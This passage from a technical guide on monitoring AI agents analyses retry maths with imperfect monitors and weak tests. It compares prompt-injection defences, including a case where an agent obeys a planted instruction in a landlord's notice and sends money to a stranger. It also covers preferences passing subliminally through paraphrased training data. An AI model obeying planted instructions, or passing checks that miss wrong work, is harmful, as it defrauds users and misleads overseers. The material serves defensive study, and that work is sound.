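The chance that a try passes, rightly or wrongly, is therefore s = a + f(1 − p). To succeed on try n, the harness must first draw n − 1 flagged outputs, which has probability (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹, and then an acceptable one that passes. Adding this up over at most N tries gives

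a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹ = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a harness that draws N outputs at once and picks at random among those that pass. As N grows, the chance of success approaches a/s, the share of passing outputs that are acceptable. More tries cannot raise it above a/s, because each one also gives a bad output another chance to pass.

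The table uses the error rates of Claude Code's classifier from the previous section, 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses, so t = 0.996 and f = 0.17. Claude Code retries instead of resampling, so the table illustrates the formula and doesn't predict Claude Code's performance. The last column is 1/s, which Mukherjee and colleagues show is the average number of draws until one passes.

| Chance that an output is acceptable (p) | Success after one try | After up to three tries | Ceiling | Average draws until one passes |
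|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 89.6% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 49.8% | 79.2% | 85.4% | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 23.0% | 39.4% | 4.0 |

When p is 0.5, allowing up to three tries leaves 79% of tasks with an acceptable output, 14% with a bad output that passed and 7% with nothing. Discarding each task at its first flag would leave 50% with an acceptable output and 8.5% with a bad one. The two extra tries therefore yield acceptable outputs for 29 more tasks in 100, but also let through 5 more bad outputs. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much damage a bad output does.

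The ceiling is easier to understand in terms of odds:

odds that a passing output is acceptable = (p / (1 − p)) × (t / f).

With these error rates, t/f is about 5.9, so the monitor turns even odds into odds of 5.9 to 1, a probability of 85%. Halving the miss rate would double those odds and raise the ceiling to 92%. False alarms matter much less. If the monitor flagged 20% of acceptable outputs instead of 0.4%, the ceiling would fall only from 85% to 82%, and the average number of draws would rise from 1.7 to 2.1.

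#### When there is only one try

With N = 1, the formula reduces to tp, which can never exceed p, so a monitor without retries cannot increase the number of tasks solved. Iyengar measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for coding agents. With one attempt per problem, the agent solved 32.5%. When a model-based monitor filtered the attempts at a threshold of 0.5, the share fell to 25.1%, a completion ratio of 0.77, because the monitor rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again. An operator might still accept that loss, since the number of solved problems doesn't measure the harm done by bad fixes.

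A monitor can be stricter when more tries are available. Iyengar's planning method chooses settings based on a labelled sample. It used no monitor when only one try was available, a lenient threshold with two tries, and a stricter threshold with four or more.

### Why real tries do worse than independent ones

The calculation uses the same probability of success, p, for every task, but p varies between real tasks. Suppose an agent produces acceptable outputs half the time and the monitor is perfect. If p is 0.5 for every task, the agent solves 87.5% of them within three tries. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the other half, it solves 50%, the same as with one try.

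Real workloads fall between these cases. Iyengar examined 10,000 stored answers from a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to each of 128 competition maths problems. On average, 27% of the answers were correct. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have produced at least one right answer for 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or 96%, of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. This shortfall can occur even when the tries at each problem are independent.

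A flag is therefore evidence about the task as well as the output. Suppose half of an operator's tasks have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, with the monitor from the table. One flag raises the chance that the task is one of the hard ones from 50% to 90%. Resampling then draws again at the same poor odds, whereas a retry may improve them.

A model intent on harm may also repeat it when asked again, so an operator cannot assume that successive tries are independent.

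Switching to a second model helps less if it fails on the same problems as the first. When Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Google's Gemma-7B, their success rates on individual problems correlated at 0.80, and on 38 of the 128 problems both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Dividing the tries between them solved 1.6 percentage points more problems, compared with the 5 points expected if they had failed independently. Among coding agents, all 175 systems whose results Iyengar examined failed on the same 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

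#### Wrong answers that fool most judges

Monitors also share mistakes. Iyengar used stored verdicts from eight language models that had judged answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, only about 15% would have got past six or more.

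Some wrong answers are more convincing than others. If the model keeps producing the same convincing wrong answer when resampled, the monitor is likely to pass it each time, and the miss rate on that task is far above the average.

Asking several judges and taking a majority vote can make this worse. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of right and wrong answers that pass one judge, and Tₖ and Fₖ the shares that pass a majority of k judgments. Iyengar proves that the extra judgments lower the ceiling when

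Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁,

that is, when voting increases the passing of wrong answers by a larger factor than the passing of right ones. On MATH-500, going from one judgment to nine raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and the share of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. The effect on final success was negligible, between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the eight extra judgments were wasted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change reduced the passing of wrong answers by a quarter. Success rose by 1.2 points with four tries per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

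Choosing the most common answer needs no monitor, but it also favours common mistakes. On the 128 maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's most common answer was right about 43% of the time, however many answers were sampled, even though the samples eventually included a right answer for 98% of the problems.

### Choosing a checker that makes different mistakes

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied which models make useful checkers. They tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, covering logic puzzles, arithmetic, maths, common sense and factual knowledge. Their measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the outputs that pass minus the accuracy of all outputs. In the notation used above,

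verifier gain = a/s − p = p(1 − p)(t − f) / s.

The gain is zero if the monitor passes bad outputs as often as good ones (t = f). It is also small when nearly all outputs are good or nearly all are bad. With the error rates in the table, the gain is 35 points at p = 0.5 but 0.8 points at p = 0.99.

Lu and colleagues tested whether verifier gain predicts the real improvement from resampling by pairing 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as checkers. Each solver drew up to ten answers, stopping when the checker passed one. Verifier gain did predict the improvement, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten tries than with three. It is probably better for ranking checkers than for forecasting the improvement, because a single average over many problems gives more weight to easy ones, whose outputs pass more often. An operator can calculate it from one round of checking, without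 resampling.

Checkers from a different model family than the solver produced the largest gains, those from the same family produced smaller gains, and models checking their own work produced the smallest. Lu and colleagues traced much of this difference to similarity between solver and checker. They compared the text of the models' solutions numerically and found that checkers passed more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were more like their own. This agrees with Ansari and colleagues' earlier finding that judges favour answers from their own family.

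Stronger reasoning models gained especially little from checking their own answers, perhaps partly because they already check while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Part of the effect may also be arithmetic, since a strong solver's high p leaves any checker less to improve. Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because better solvers also accepted more of their own wrong answers. The models in the study are all old now, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so the ranking of checkers is more likely to carry over to current models than the size of the gains.

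Gains were also larger on maths, logic and Sudoku than on factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku grid takes much less work than filling one in, but checking a statement about chemistry takes roughly the same knowledge as making it. If an agent can't determine who owns a branch, another model with the same information probably can't either.

### Dividing tries among tasks

An operator with many unfinished tasks and a fixed budget has to decide which of them get another try. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, starts with the case where the operator sets the number of tries per task in advance. If a task succeeds with probability p per try, k tries solve it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and one more try adds

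p(1 − p)ᵏ.

A fourth try raises the chance of solving a task at least once by 10.5 percentage points if each try succeeds with probability p = 0.25. The gain is only 0.1 points when p = 0.9, because the first three tries have almost certainly solved the task, and 1 point when p = 0.01, because the fourth try will probably fail too. After k tries, the next one adds the most when p = 1/(k + 1).

Writing r = −ln(1 − p), the best number of tries for a task is

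k* = max(0, ln(r/λ) / r),

where λ is a cut-off that depends on the budget. Tasks with r below λ get nothing. Above it, the number of tries rises with p to a peak at tasks of middling difficulty and then falls, because easy tasks need only a few. A larger budget lowers the cut-off and moves the peak towards harder tasks.

Many developers instead give the hardest tasks the most tries. Of 221 papers on dividing computing among inputs, Bae found at least 13 that follow this rule. Bae used stored answers to compare such rules with the best possible division of tries, with an average budget of 16 tries per problem. When models solved more than a quarter of problems per try, the best of these rules achieved at least half of the possible gain over giving every problem the same number of tries. When models solved less than a tenth, it achieved at most 13% of that gain, even though Bae gave it the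 true success rates.

#### What a monitor changes

With a monitor, the harness can stop working on a task as soon as an output passes. Iyengar simulated this for competition programming problems. When each problem had its own budget, stopping early saved up to 25% of the compute and left the success rate almost unchanged. When the harness used the saved compute on unsolved problems, the success rate rose by about half a percentage point.

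If the operator knows nothing about individual tasks, the best policy is to try each unsolved task in turn. Bae improved on this only by using a related model's record on the same tasks. The method, Thompson Sampling, draws a plausible success rate for each task from what is known so far and tries the task with the highest rate. On the hardest workload, with 16 tries per problem, the share solved rose from 14% to 27%. Such records exist for recurring work, like a nightly test suite. For new tasks, the substitutes were poor. When strong models estimated the difficulty of the hard maths problems from their text, the share solved by the weakest models rose by at most 1.7 percentage points.

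The improvement also depends on a low miss rate. The table shows the gain in problems solved, in percentage points, from using Thompson Sampling instead of taking turns, again with 16 tries per problem.

| Problems and model | Perfect monitor | 2% misses | 5% misses | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Pythia-1.4B | +11.1 | +6.7 | +0.6 | +12.1 |
| Maths, Pythia-6.9B | +11.7 | +7.3 | +0.3 | +11.6 |
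| Maths, Gemma-2B | +3.4 | +1.9 | 0.0 | +4.7 |
| Programming, Llama-3-8B | +3.3 | +1.9 | +0.3 | +3.1 |

At a 2% miss rate, a cleverer policy loses roughly 40% of its gain over taking turns, and at 5% it loses almost all of it. A task leaves the pool when any output passes, right or wrong, so at a 5% miss rate, a hopeless task that gets 16 tries has a 56% chance of leaving with a wrong answer. Taking turns then wastes few tries on hopeless tasks, and a cleverer policy can save little. Even a 20% false alarm rate hardly matters, because a false alarm only sends the task back for another try.

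These thresholds apply to very hard work, since the models in the table solved only 1% to 9% of problems per try. For the weakest model, a checker that misses 5% of wrong answers would pass almost four wrong answers for each right one. The odds formula implies that an agent that gets half its outputs right can tolerate a much higher miss rate. Bae also tested only independent tries, not retrying with feedback, as coding agents do, where each attempt depends on the previous ones.

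### Proof checkers and weak tests

With a monitor that never passes a bad output, f = 0 and the success formula becomes

1 − (1 − tp)ᴺ.

If a checker rejects every bad output, retrying brings the chance of ending up with a correct one close to 1 for any task the model can solve at all, however rarely. Machine-checked proof is the clearest example. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a computer checks every step and rejects any proof with a gap. If a model writes a valid proof once in 1,000 tries, finding one takes 1,000 tries on average, but the proof that passes is correct. If the checker missed just 1% of bad proofs, the chance that the same model's accepted proof was valid would be at most about 9%, however many retries were allowed.

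Lean checks the theorem as written, so a person still has to confirm that it states the intended claim. Few of an agent's everyday actions allow this kind of proof, but an operator can sometimes check a narrow point almost as reliably. For example, a program can look up a branch's owner in the repository's records, and a persuasive argument won't change the result.

Weak tests are the opposite case. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems with a few tests for each, and HumanEval+ adds many more. Iyengar used the original tests as the monitor and the extended ones to decide which programs were really correct. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this miss rate rose steadily with the model's ability (rank correlation 0.97), plausibly because a strong model gets the ordinary cases right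 and its remaining mistakes are in unusual cases that the original tests don't cover.

Retrying until a program passes such tests selects for passing, whether or not the program is correct. Suppose a model writes a correct program for a hard problem 10% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program and 31% of wrong ones. After one try, the chance of having accepted a wrong program is 28%. After up to ten tries, it is 73%, and the chance of having accepted a correct one is only 26%. An operator who counted every passing program as a success would see the success rate rise from 38% to 99%.

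Since the miss rate depends on the agent as well as the tests, the operator has to measure it again after switching models. Monitors that give a score are easier to correct. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 scoring models Iyengar examined passed more wrong answers from a stronger model than from a weaker one. After Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each answering model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. A test that either passes or fails has no threshold to adjust, so the operator has to write better tests.

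### Measuring the rates on real tasks

An operator can estimate the formula's p, t and f from a sample of tasks with known correct outcomes. Iyengar usually drew 32 outputs for each task in half of a benchmark, used them to choose the settings, and tested those settings on the other half. In every case, some version of this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model or always checking as much as possible, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case.

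Keeping the results separate for each task is important. When Iyengar averaged the judges' error rates over all GPQA questions, the formula predicted that using nine judgments instead of one would add 10 points with 64 tries, but the actual gain was 4.8 points. The average hid how much judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question.

A sample of outputs can also be used to compare ways of choosing among them. On MATH-500, choosing the output with the highest combined score from many weak checkers gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for outputs that a judge had passed. On GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, less than a single judge's 46–49%.

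Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, examined 185 sets of scored answers in which the harness keeps the answer with the highest score. In the median set, accuracy was within about 3 percentage points of its best value by the tenth try, so further tries could add little. With 64 tries, about three quarters of the variation in whether the selected answer was right came from differences between questions. An operator who wants to predict results on new work will therefore usually learn more from adding tasks than from drawing more outputs for the same ones.

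Confirming small differences takes many answers. For 100 questions and up to 64 tries each, 6,400 answers are enough to estimate accuracy at every number of tries. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that all 64 estimates are within about 3 points takes 192,000 answers with a standard design, which Sarkar and Baichoo reduced to 79,133 with a more efficient one. A few hundred outputs can show whether resampling helps a lot, but they are too few to reliably distinguish the accuracy of eight tries from that of ten.

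## Rewriting suspect text instead of discarding it

Resampling and retrying replace a flagged output with a new one. When most of the output is good, rephrasing can keep that part and change the rest. This is easy with the branch-deleting command, because it is a list with only one wrong item. In ordinary prose, the bad part is rarely so easy to separate. A language model usually has to do the rewriting, and it may remove too much or too little.

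Developers rewrite text at three points:

- Before an agent reads it. A web page or file may contain a planted instruction, and the rewriter tries to remove it and leave the facts.
- After a model has written it and before anything uses it. The text may be a command, a report or the agent's own earlier reasoning, which the agent rereads at each step.
- Before another model trains on it. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and the writer's flaws can pass to the new model.

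A method that works at one of these points can fail at another, because the harm can come from a text's content or from its author's wording.

### Removing every instruction

Soft Instruction Control, a defence against prompt injection by Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues, rewrites every tool result before the agent reads it. In the version tested by Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, the procedure has four steps:

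1. The harness adds a harmless test sentence to the tool result, an instruction to clean the windows.
2. A model rewrites the result, replacing each instruction with a placeholder and leaving everything else alone.
3. The harness looks for the test sentence. If it is still there, the rewriter has failed and planted text may have taken it over, so the work halts.
4. A detector, which is another model call, reads the cleaned text and answers whether it still contains an instruction. If it does, the work halts. Otherwise the agent receives the cleaned text.

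Both checks look only for instructions the rewriter left in, not for facts it removed. The rewriter's prompt also tells it to put security ahead of information when it is unsure.

If a task halts whenever the detector flags a tool result, even a low rate of false alarms can stop many harmless tasks. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of harmless results, a task with 50 of them would have a 64% chance of halting. The rewriter doesn't see the user's request, so it can't distinguish an instruction that the task depends on from an irrelevant one. Software projects contain many useful instructions, such as which command builds the program or which folder must not be changed.

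### Six defences and a needed cue

Mavali and colleagues built the Task Alignment Benchmark (TAB) to measure this problem. They took 89 tasks for agents that work in a terminal, such as recovering lost work in a repository, and removed necessary details from each request, such as a port number, a file path or the cause of a fault. They then put the missing information back as a cue where the agent was likely to look, for example in a code comment or a command's output, and placed an irrelevant instruction beside it.

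In one task, the agent must recover records from a database. According to the cue, a log file is damaged and there should be 11 records. The irrelevant instruction is to save the operating system's kernel version to a file, which is harmless but not part of the task.

The table shows the share of tasks that three models finished under each defence, with the completion ratio in brackets. The last column gives the share of runs in which GPT-5.4 mini carried out the irrelevant instruction.

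| Defence | Treatment of tool results | MiniMax-M2.7 | Qwen-3.6-35B | GPT-5.4 mini | Irrelevant instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 36.0% | 26.8% | 35.7% | 65% |
| Soft Instruction Control | Rewrites all of them | 10.1% (0.28) | 2.7% (0.10) | 1.1% (0.03) | 3% |
| PromptArmor | Rewrites those that a detector flags | 25.8% (0.72) | 18.8% (0.70) | 28.4% (0.80) | 43% |
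| Firewall | Rewrites all of them with the user's task in view | 3.0% (0.08) | 4.1% (0.15) | 24.1% (0.68) | 18% |
| Task Shield | Adds a notice listing irrelevant instructions | 5.1% (0.14) | 4.6% (0.17) | 32.5% (0.91) | 7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks them as untrusted data | 33.7% (0.94) | 22.3% (0.83) | 34.1% (0.96) | 28% |
| Repeated user prompt | Adds the user's request after each one | 31.1% (0.86) | 18.6% (0.69) | 30.2% (0.85) | 15% |

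With Soft Instruction Control, agents failed 72% to 97% of the tasks they would otherwise have finished. Mavali and colleagues explain that the rewriter removed the cue along with the irrelevant instruction. With GPT-5.4 mini, halting probably also contributed, since the planted text appeared in only 52% of runs, compared with 85% without a defence.

PromptArmor used the same prompts but rewrote only what the detector flagged and never halted the work. It kept 70% to 80% of the tasks but stopped far fewer of the irrelevant instructions.

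The figures for Firewall and Task Shield with MiniMax and Qwen may be very low because the runs broke down before most agents reached the planted text, which appeared only 6% to 7% of the time. The extra model calls may have used up the time limit. Overzealous rewriting cannot be the cause, because Task Shield doesn't delete anything. The results with GPT-5.4 mini are a better guide to these two defences, but each defence had only one run per task with that model, so a difference of two or three tasks could easily be chance.

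With GPT-5.4 mini, Task Shield did best. It extracts each instruction from a tool result, scores how much the instruction contributes to the user's task and warns the agent about any that score zero. The original text stays in place, so a mistaken warning doesn't remove the cue. Claude Code's scanner for planted instructions takes the same approach.

The agent's own judgement can matter more than any of these defences. Without any defence, Claude Opus 4.7 finished 56% of the TAB tasks and followed only about 6% of the irrelevant instructions it saw. GPT-5.5 finished 62% of the tasks but followed 73% of the irrelevant instructions. An operator whose model already ignores most irrelevant text gains little from a rewriter that might remove the cue.

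### Rewriting only what drives a risky action

A more selective defence waits until the agent proposes an action that could do harm, and then asks which text led to it. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure this by leaving out one piece of the context at a time. Let C be the full context, Y the proposed action and X one piece of the context, such as the user's request or a tool result. The leave-one-out score is

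Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X),

where P is the probability that a model would produce the action. A high score means that the action becomes much less likely once X is gone. Kim and colleagues divide the score by the number of tokens in the action to get an average per token, Δ̄(X). They flag a tool result S if

Δ̄(S) > Δ̄(U) − τ,

where U is the user's request and τ is a threshold. With τ = 0, the default, the rule flags any tool result that influences the action more than the user's request does. A larger τ flags more results, and a very large one flags them all. Dividing by length makes no difference when τ is 0, but it allows the same nonzero τ to work for short and long actions.

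Suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's email and the agent proposes a payment instead. The payment call is 20 tokens, and its log-probability is −4 with the full context, −5 without the user's request and −24 without the email. The request's score is therefore 1/20 = 0.05 per token, and the email's is 20/20 = 1. The rule flags the email because the call would be about 500 million times less likely without it.

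A model then rewrites the flagged text, with the user's request and the name of the proposed tool in view. The harness replaces the reasoning the agent wrote after that text with a placeholder, and the agent generates its action again from the cleaned context. In the published procedure, the harness runs this new action without another check, so an operator with a separate monitor should have that monitor check the action first.

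The rule will sometimes flag honest text. When the task is to pay a bill described in a file, for instance, the file may well score higher than the request. The task then succeeds only if the rewriter keeps the account number and the amount. This rewriter is more likely to keep them than the one in Soft Instruction Control, because it is given the user's request.

#### Erasing the reasoning

Cleaning the source can come too late if the agent has already accepted the planted instruction. In one of the paper's examples, a user told an agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow them. The file contained a real notice raising the rent by 100 and a planted instruction to transfer money to a stranger. The rewriter removed the planted instruction, but the agent had already written in its reasoning that it must make the transfer, and it sent the money. When the harness erased that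 reasoning too, the agent made a new plan from the cleaned notice and updated the rent payment.

Erasing an agent's reasoning from its context is one way of rewriting what a model wrote before anything uses it, and Kim and colleagues measured its effect separately. Averaged over three models and three kinds of attack, erasure reduced the attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%. Agents finished about as many tasks with it (75.1%) as without it (74.6%). However, the AgentDojo tasks are fairly short, and an agent several hours into a job might have to repeat much more thinking. Erasure also makes failures harder to investigate, so the operator should keep a copy of the reasoning outside the agent's context.

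#### Selective and constant rewriting compared

The next table compares CausalArmor with PromptArmor, which examines every tool result. Tasks finished and time taken come from runs without an attack, and time is given as a multiple of the undefended agent's time. Attack success is the average over the three kinds of attack.

| Agent's model | Defence | Tasks finished | Completion ratio | Attack success | Time taken |
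|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 53.6% | | 17.2% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 41.2% | 0.77 | 0.3% | 2.44 |
| | CausalArmor | 56.3% | 1.05 | 0.5% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 89.4% | | 8.2% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 74.2% | 0.83 | 0.0% | 2.20 |
| | CausalArmor | 82.5% | 0.92 | 0.2% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 92.8% | | 6.5% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 77.3% | 0.83 | 0.2% | 1.78 |
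| | CausalArmor | 86.6% | 0.93 | 0.1% | 1.22 |

Both defences stopped nearly all attacks, but selective rewriting lost less work and added much less delay. DRIFT, which combines constant rewriting with a fixed plan and rules for each task, took 4.7 to 5.8 times as long as running with no defence.

Kim and colleagues describe CausalArmor's task completion as close to that of an undefended agent, which slightly overstates the results for the two stronger models. With Gemini 3 Pro, the agent finished 84 of 97 tasks with CausalArmor and 90 without it. That difference could be chance, but the agent with Claude Sonnet 4 lost about as many. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, newer models resisted most injections unaided, so CausalArmor would now add less protection for the same loss in completed tasks.

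CausalArmor also did well in a harder test, a simulated shop where the attacker could follow the conversation and adapt. Attack success fell from 88.9% to 3.7%. The share of tasks finished when there was no attack fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, a completion ratio of 0.96, and the agent took 38% longer.

The paper also derives an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds at any point in a task:

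P(success) ≤ T × m × e^−(β + γ).

T is the number of steps and m is the number of harmful actions available. β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action once the suspect text is gone, and γ measures how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With 20 steps, five harmful actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is about 0.5%. But the formula assumes that the rewriting works at every step, so an operator cannot use it to estimate how often the rewriting will fail.

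The score requires a model that reports the probability of a given text, which many closed models don't. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate it with a small open model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, as a proxy. Proxy models below about 8 billion parameters missed more attacks. The saving also depends on risky actions being rare. For a coding agent, almost any shell command could count as risky, so the harness would have to calculate scores at nearly every step. Kim and colleagues didn't test coding agents or tasks like TAB's, where the text that leads to an action may itself be the cue.

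#### Rewriting by fixed rules

*SPILLWAY* rewrites text with fixed rules instead of a model call. The rules remove forged messages, passages that address the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's bank account has changed. The rules and *SPILLWAY*'s checks on actions together added less than half a second per task.

Fixed rules are fast and predictable, but they apply regardless of context. When a passage addresses the agent, the rule cuts everything from there to the end of the tool result, including any facts that follow. The rule about bank accounts would also remove a supplier's genuine notice. One pattern matches AgentDojo's standard attack directly, so *SPILLWAY*'s perfect score against that attack is a best case.

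### Google's test of paraphrasing

Paraphrasing puts the whole text into new words without trying to find the instructions in it. Google tested this defence by having a second model paraphrase each retrieved email before Gemini read it (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). The researchers expected many attacks to depend on exact wording and so fail once paraphrased.

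To test how paraphrasing affects ordinary work, Shi and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 summarise 1,000 emails under ten different prompts and scored the 10,000 summaries automatically. With paraphrasing, the average score rose from 0.287 to 0.305 for the Flash model and from 0.297 to 0.316 for Pro, small changes given a standard deviation of about 0.08. But the emails were spam, and a summary can leave out most of an email's details and still be good, so a paraphrased invoice with one wrong digit could still produce an excellent summary. The researchers expect paraphrasing to do more damage to complicated text and acknowledge that their data may not show it.

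The protection varied with the attack and the model. On Gemini 1.5, paraphrasing cut the success rates of two of three automated attack methods from between 84% and 99% to 1% or less, but the third still succeeded 36% to 40% of the time. The paper describes attack success as close to zero across all attacks, which is wrong for one of the three methods. On Gemini 2.0, in a test with calendar entries instead of emails, the same three methods succeeded 18%, 53% and 77% of the time. When the researchers developed the attacks with the paraphraser in place, the most successful reached 95%.

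One would expect these results from a faithful paraphrase. It removes odd strings of characters that only work verbatim, but it preserves meaning, so it can leave a plain-language instruction intact.

Paraphrasing also needs an extra model call, and the main model can't start until that call has finished. A classifier can run alongside the main model, because the harness can discard the answer if the classifier flags the input. The paraphraser also has to rewrite the whole text, so it needs more compute as the input gets longer, whereas a classifier may need to output only one word. A smaller paraphraser would use less compute but, as Shi and colleagues warn, might lose more detail. If the paraphraser refuses to handle a suspicious text, the refusal acts as an extra filter, but a paraphraser that is stricter than the main model also blocks work the main model would have done.

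### Training data that keeps its author's habits

Paraphrasing fails against plain instructions because it keeps the meaning. In training data, it can fail because the rewriter's wording carries information that isn't part of the meaning. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's preferences from unrelated text, such as lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. A developer might hope that paraphrasing a model's suspect output would remove such traces.

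Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether paraphrases can carry the traces. They told a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved a particular animal, then had it faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes and software updates. A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words associated with the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of these paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

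Student models trained on paraphrases by a model that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students trained on paraphrases by a copy of the model without that preference. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles but only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the 3.6-point difference for owls could be chance.

The preference transferred even through sentences that contradicted it. When the model that preferred dolphins paraphrased attacks on dolphins, its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. The second model's accuracy scores could not reveal this, because the paraphrases were accurate. An operator who doubts a model should therefore not let it do the rewriting, however carefully someone checks the meaning afterwards.

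Favourite animals are harmless stand-ins for worse traits, and only two of the five preferences passed on strongly. In related experiments, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences passed on this way only when training updated a small set of added weights, not the whole model. The danger may therefore depend on how the developer trains the model.

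#### Would a different rewriter help?

Gisler and colleagues used the same model as rewriter and student, so their experiment can't show whether rewriting with a clean model from another developer would remove the trait. Blank and colleagues give some reason to expect it would help. They found that a preference acts largely like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. The student learns a similar vector from the text.

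The traces that such a vector leaves in unrelated text are mostly specific to one model. When Blank and colleagues applied a model's own vector for a trait, the model got better at predicting text it had written under the influence of that trait. The effect was weaker and less reliable on text by another model, and in one case prediction got worse. A rewriter from another model family should therefore replace many of the original model's traces with its own, which the student would be less able to pick up.

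That evidence is indirect, because Blank and colleagues studied learning between models, not the cleaning of suspect text. A rewriter also keeps the original's facts, order and emphasis, which may carry part of the trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that students still acquired traits from paraphrased data in many of the configurations tested, so an operator should not assume that paraphrasing will always remove a trait.

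A developer can test whether rewriting removes a model's preference from training data, and whether the rewriter must come from another model family. A model with a known preference writes the data. Three students of the same type as that model then train on different versions: the original, one rewritten by a clean copy of the model, and one rewritten by a clean model from another family. If only the rewriter from another family removes the preference, the change of model family was responsible. If neither rewriter removes it, the preference is in the content or structure that both preserved.

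Changing the training procedure may work better than rewriting the text. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* proposes liminal training, a modified procedure that suppressed the traits and kept more of the improvement in school-level maths than freezing some of the model's layers did. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that its method, STIFLE, can detect and prevent the transfer of traits without reducing performance on the intended task.

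### Checking what the rewrite kept

An operator can catch many lost details with a program that lists the amounts, dates, addresses, file paths and version numbers in the original text, then looks for each one in the rewrite. Many of the details that TAB's agents needed were values like these. Some values ought to disappear, such as an attacker's account number, so the program should report both what is missing and whether the task needs it.

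Exact matching can't detect a change of meaning. In the experiment by Gisler and colleagues, one sentence argued for moving money away from dolphins, but the paraphrase recommended moving it towards them, and the first judge accepted this. A second model should therefore compare the two versions, with instructions that list likely errors such as reversed meaning, softened warnings and dropped conditions. Because this model reads the suspect text, it should have no tools and give only one of a few fixed answers, like the quarantined reader of bug reports described earlier.

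The same experiment shows roughly how much extra work such a check creates. The first judge accepted 84% to 87% of the paraphrases of ordinary sentences, so one acceptable paraphrase took about 1.2 attempts. For hostile sentences about animals, it accepted 39% to 59%, so each acceptable paraphrase took up to 2.6 attempts. A second judge rejected only 1% to 2% of the paraphrases the first had accepted. Of those the first had rejected, it would have accepted 8% to 9% for ordinary sentences and 35% to 52% for hostile ones, so a strict judge may reject many usable paraphrases of difficult text. The researchers inspected by hand the paraphrases that the first judge accepted and the second rejected, but they did no broader human check of accuracy, so both models may have missed the same errors.

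The final test measures the completion ratio on harmless documents. Some should contain instructions that the task needs, because a rewriter that deletes all instructions will look harmless on documents that have none. It also helps to run each task with the needed detail removed. Mavali and colleagues found six tasks that a strong agent could solve without that detail, and such tasks can't show whether a rewriter preserved it.

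For each failed task, the operator should log whether the work halted, the rewriter removed something necessary, or the agent failed despite having everything it needed. Frequent halts suggest that the detector is too strict. If the rewriter keeps removing necessary details, the operator can give it the user's request or switch from deleting text to adding warnings. The operator should also store the original where the agent can't read it. If a supplier asks why a payment went to an old account, the bookkeeper can then check whether the rewriter removed a fraudulent change-of-account notice or a real one. *SPILLWAY* also keeps the passages it removes and uses them as evidence when it checks later actions.

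## Handing the work to a person, or stopping

If the agent keeps proposing flagged actions, or the rewriter keeps removing something the task needs, the operator can pass the task to a weaker but more trusted model, ask a person to decide, or stop. A weaker model answers immediately but may do the job badly. A person may take hours to become available and then several minutes to review the work. Stopping takes no further effort, but the user gets no result and the agent may leave something half finished.

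### Falling back to a weaker model

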